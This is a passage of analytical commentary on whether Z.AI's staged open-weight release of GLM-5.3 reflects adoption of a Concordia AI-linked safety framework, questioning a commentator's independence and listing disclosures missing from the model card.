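The release of GLM-5.3 is encouraging but does not show that the framework has been adopted. The release came first and the framework uses it as an example, so the release may have influenced the framework. The two may also have developed together, since Concordia AI had already held its workshops on open-weight models. Wagner told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. He saw this as a sign that risk management for open models in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner knows the field well, but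 he works for Concordia AI and later commented on the framework, so his assessment is not independent.

The model card for *GLM-5.3* lists the model's hacking scores and explains how Z.AI obtained them, but it does not include the model's risk zone, the results of any attempts by Z.AI to remove the safeguards, or the company's reasons for releasing the weights. A future release in which Z.AI published all three would be better evidence.
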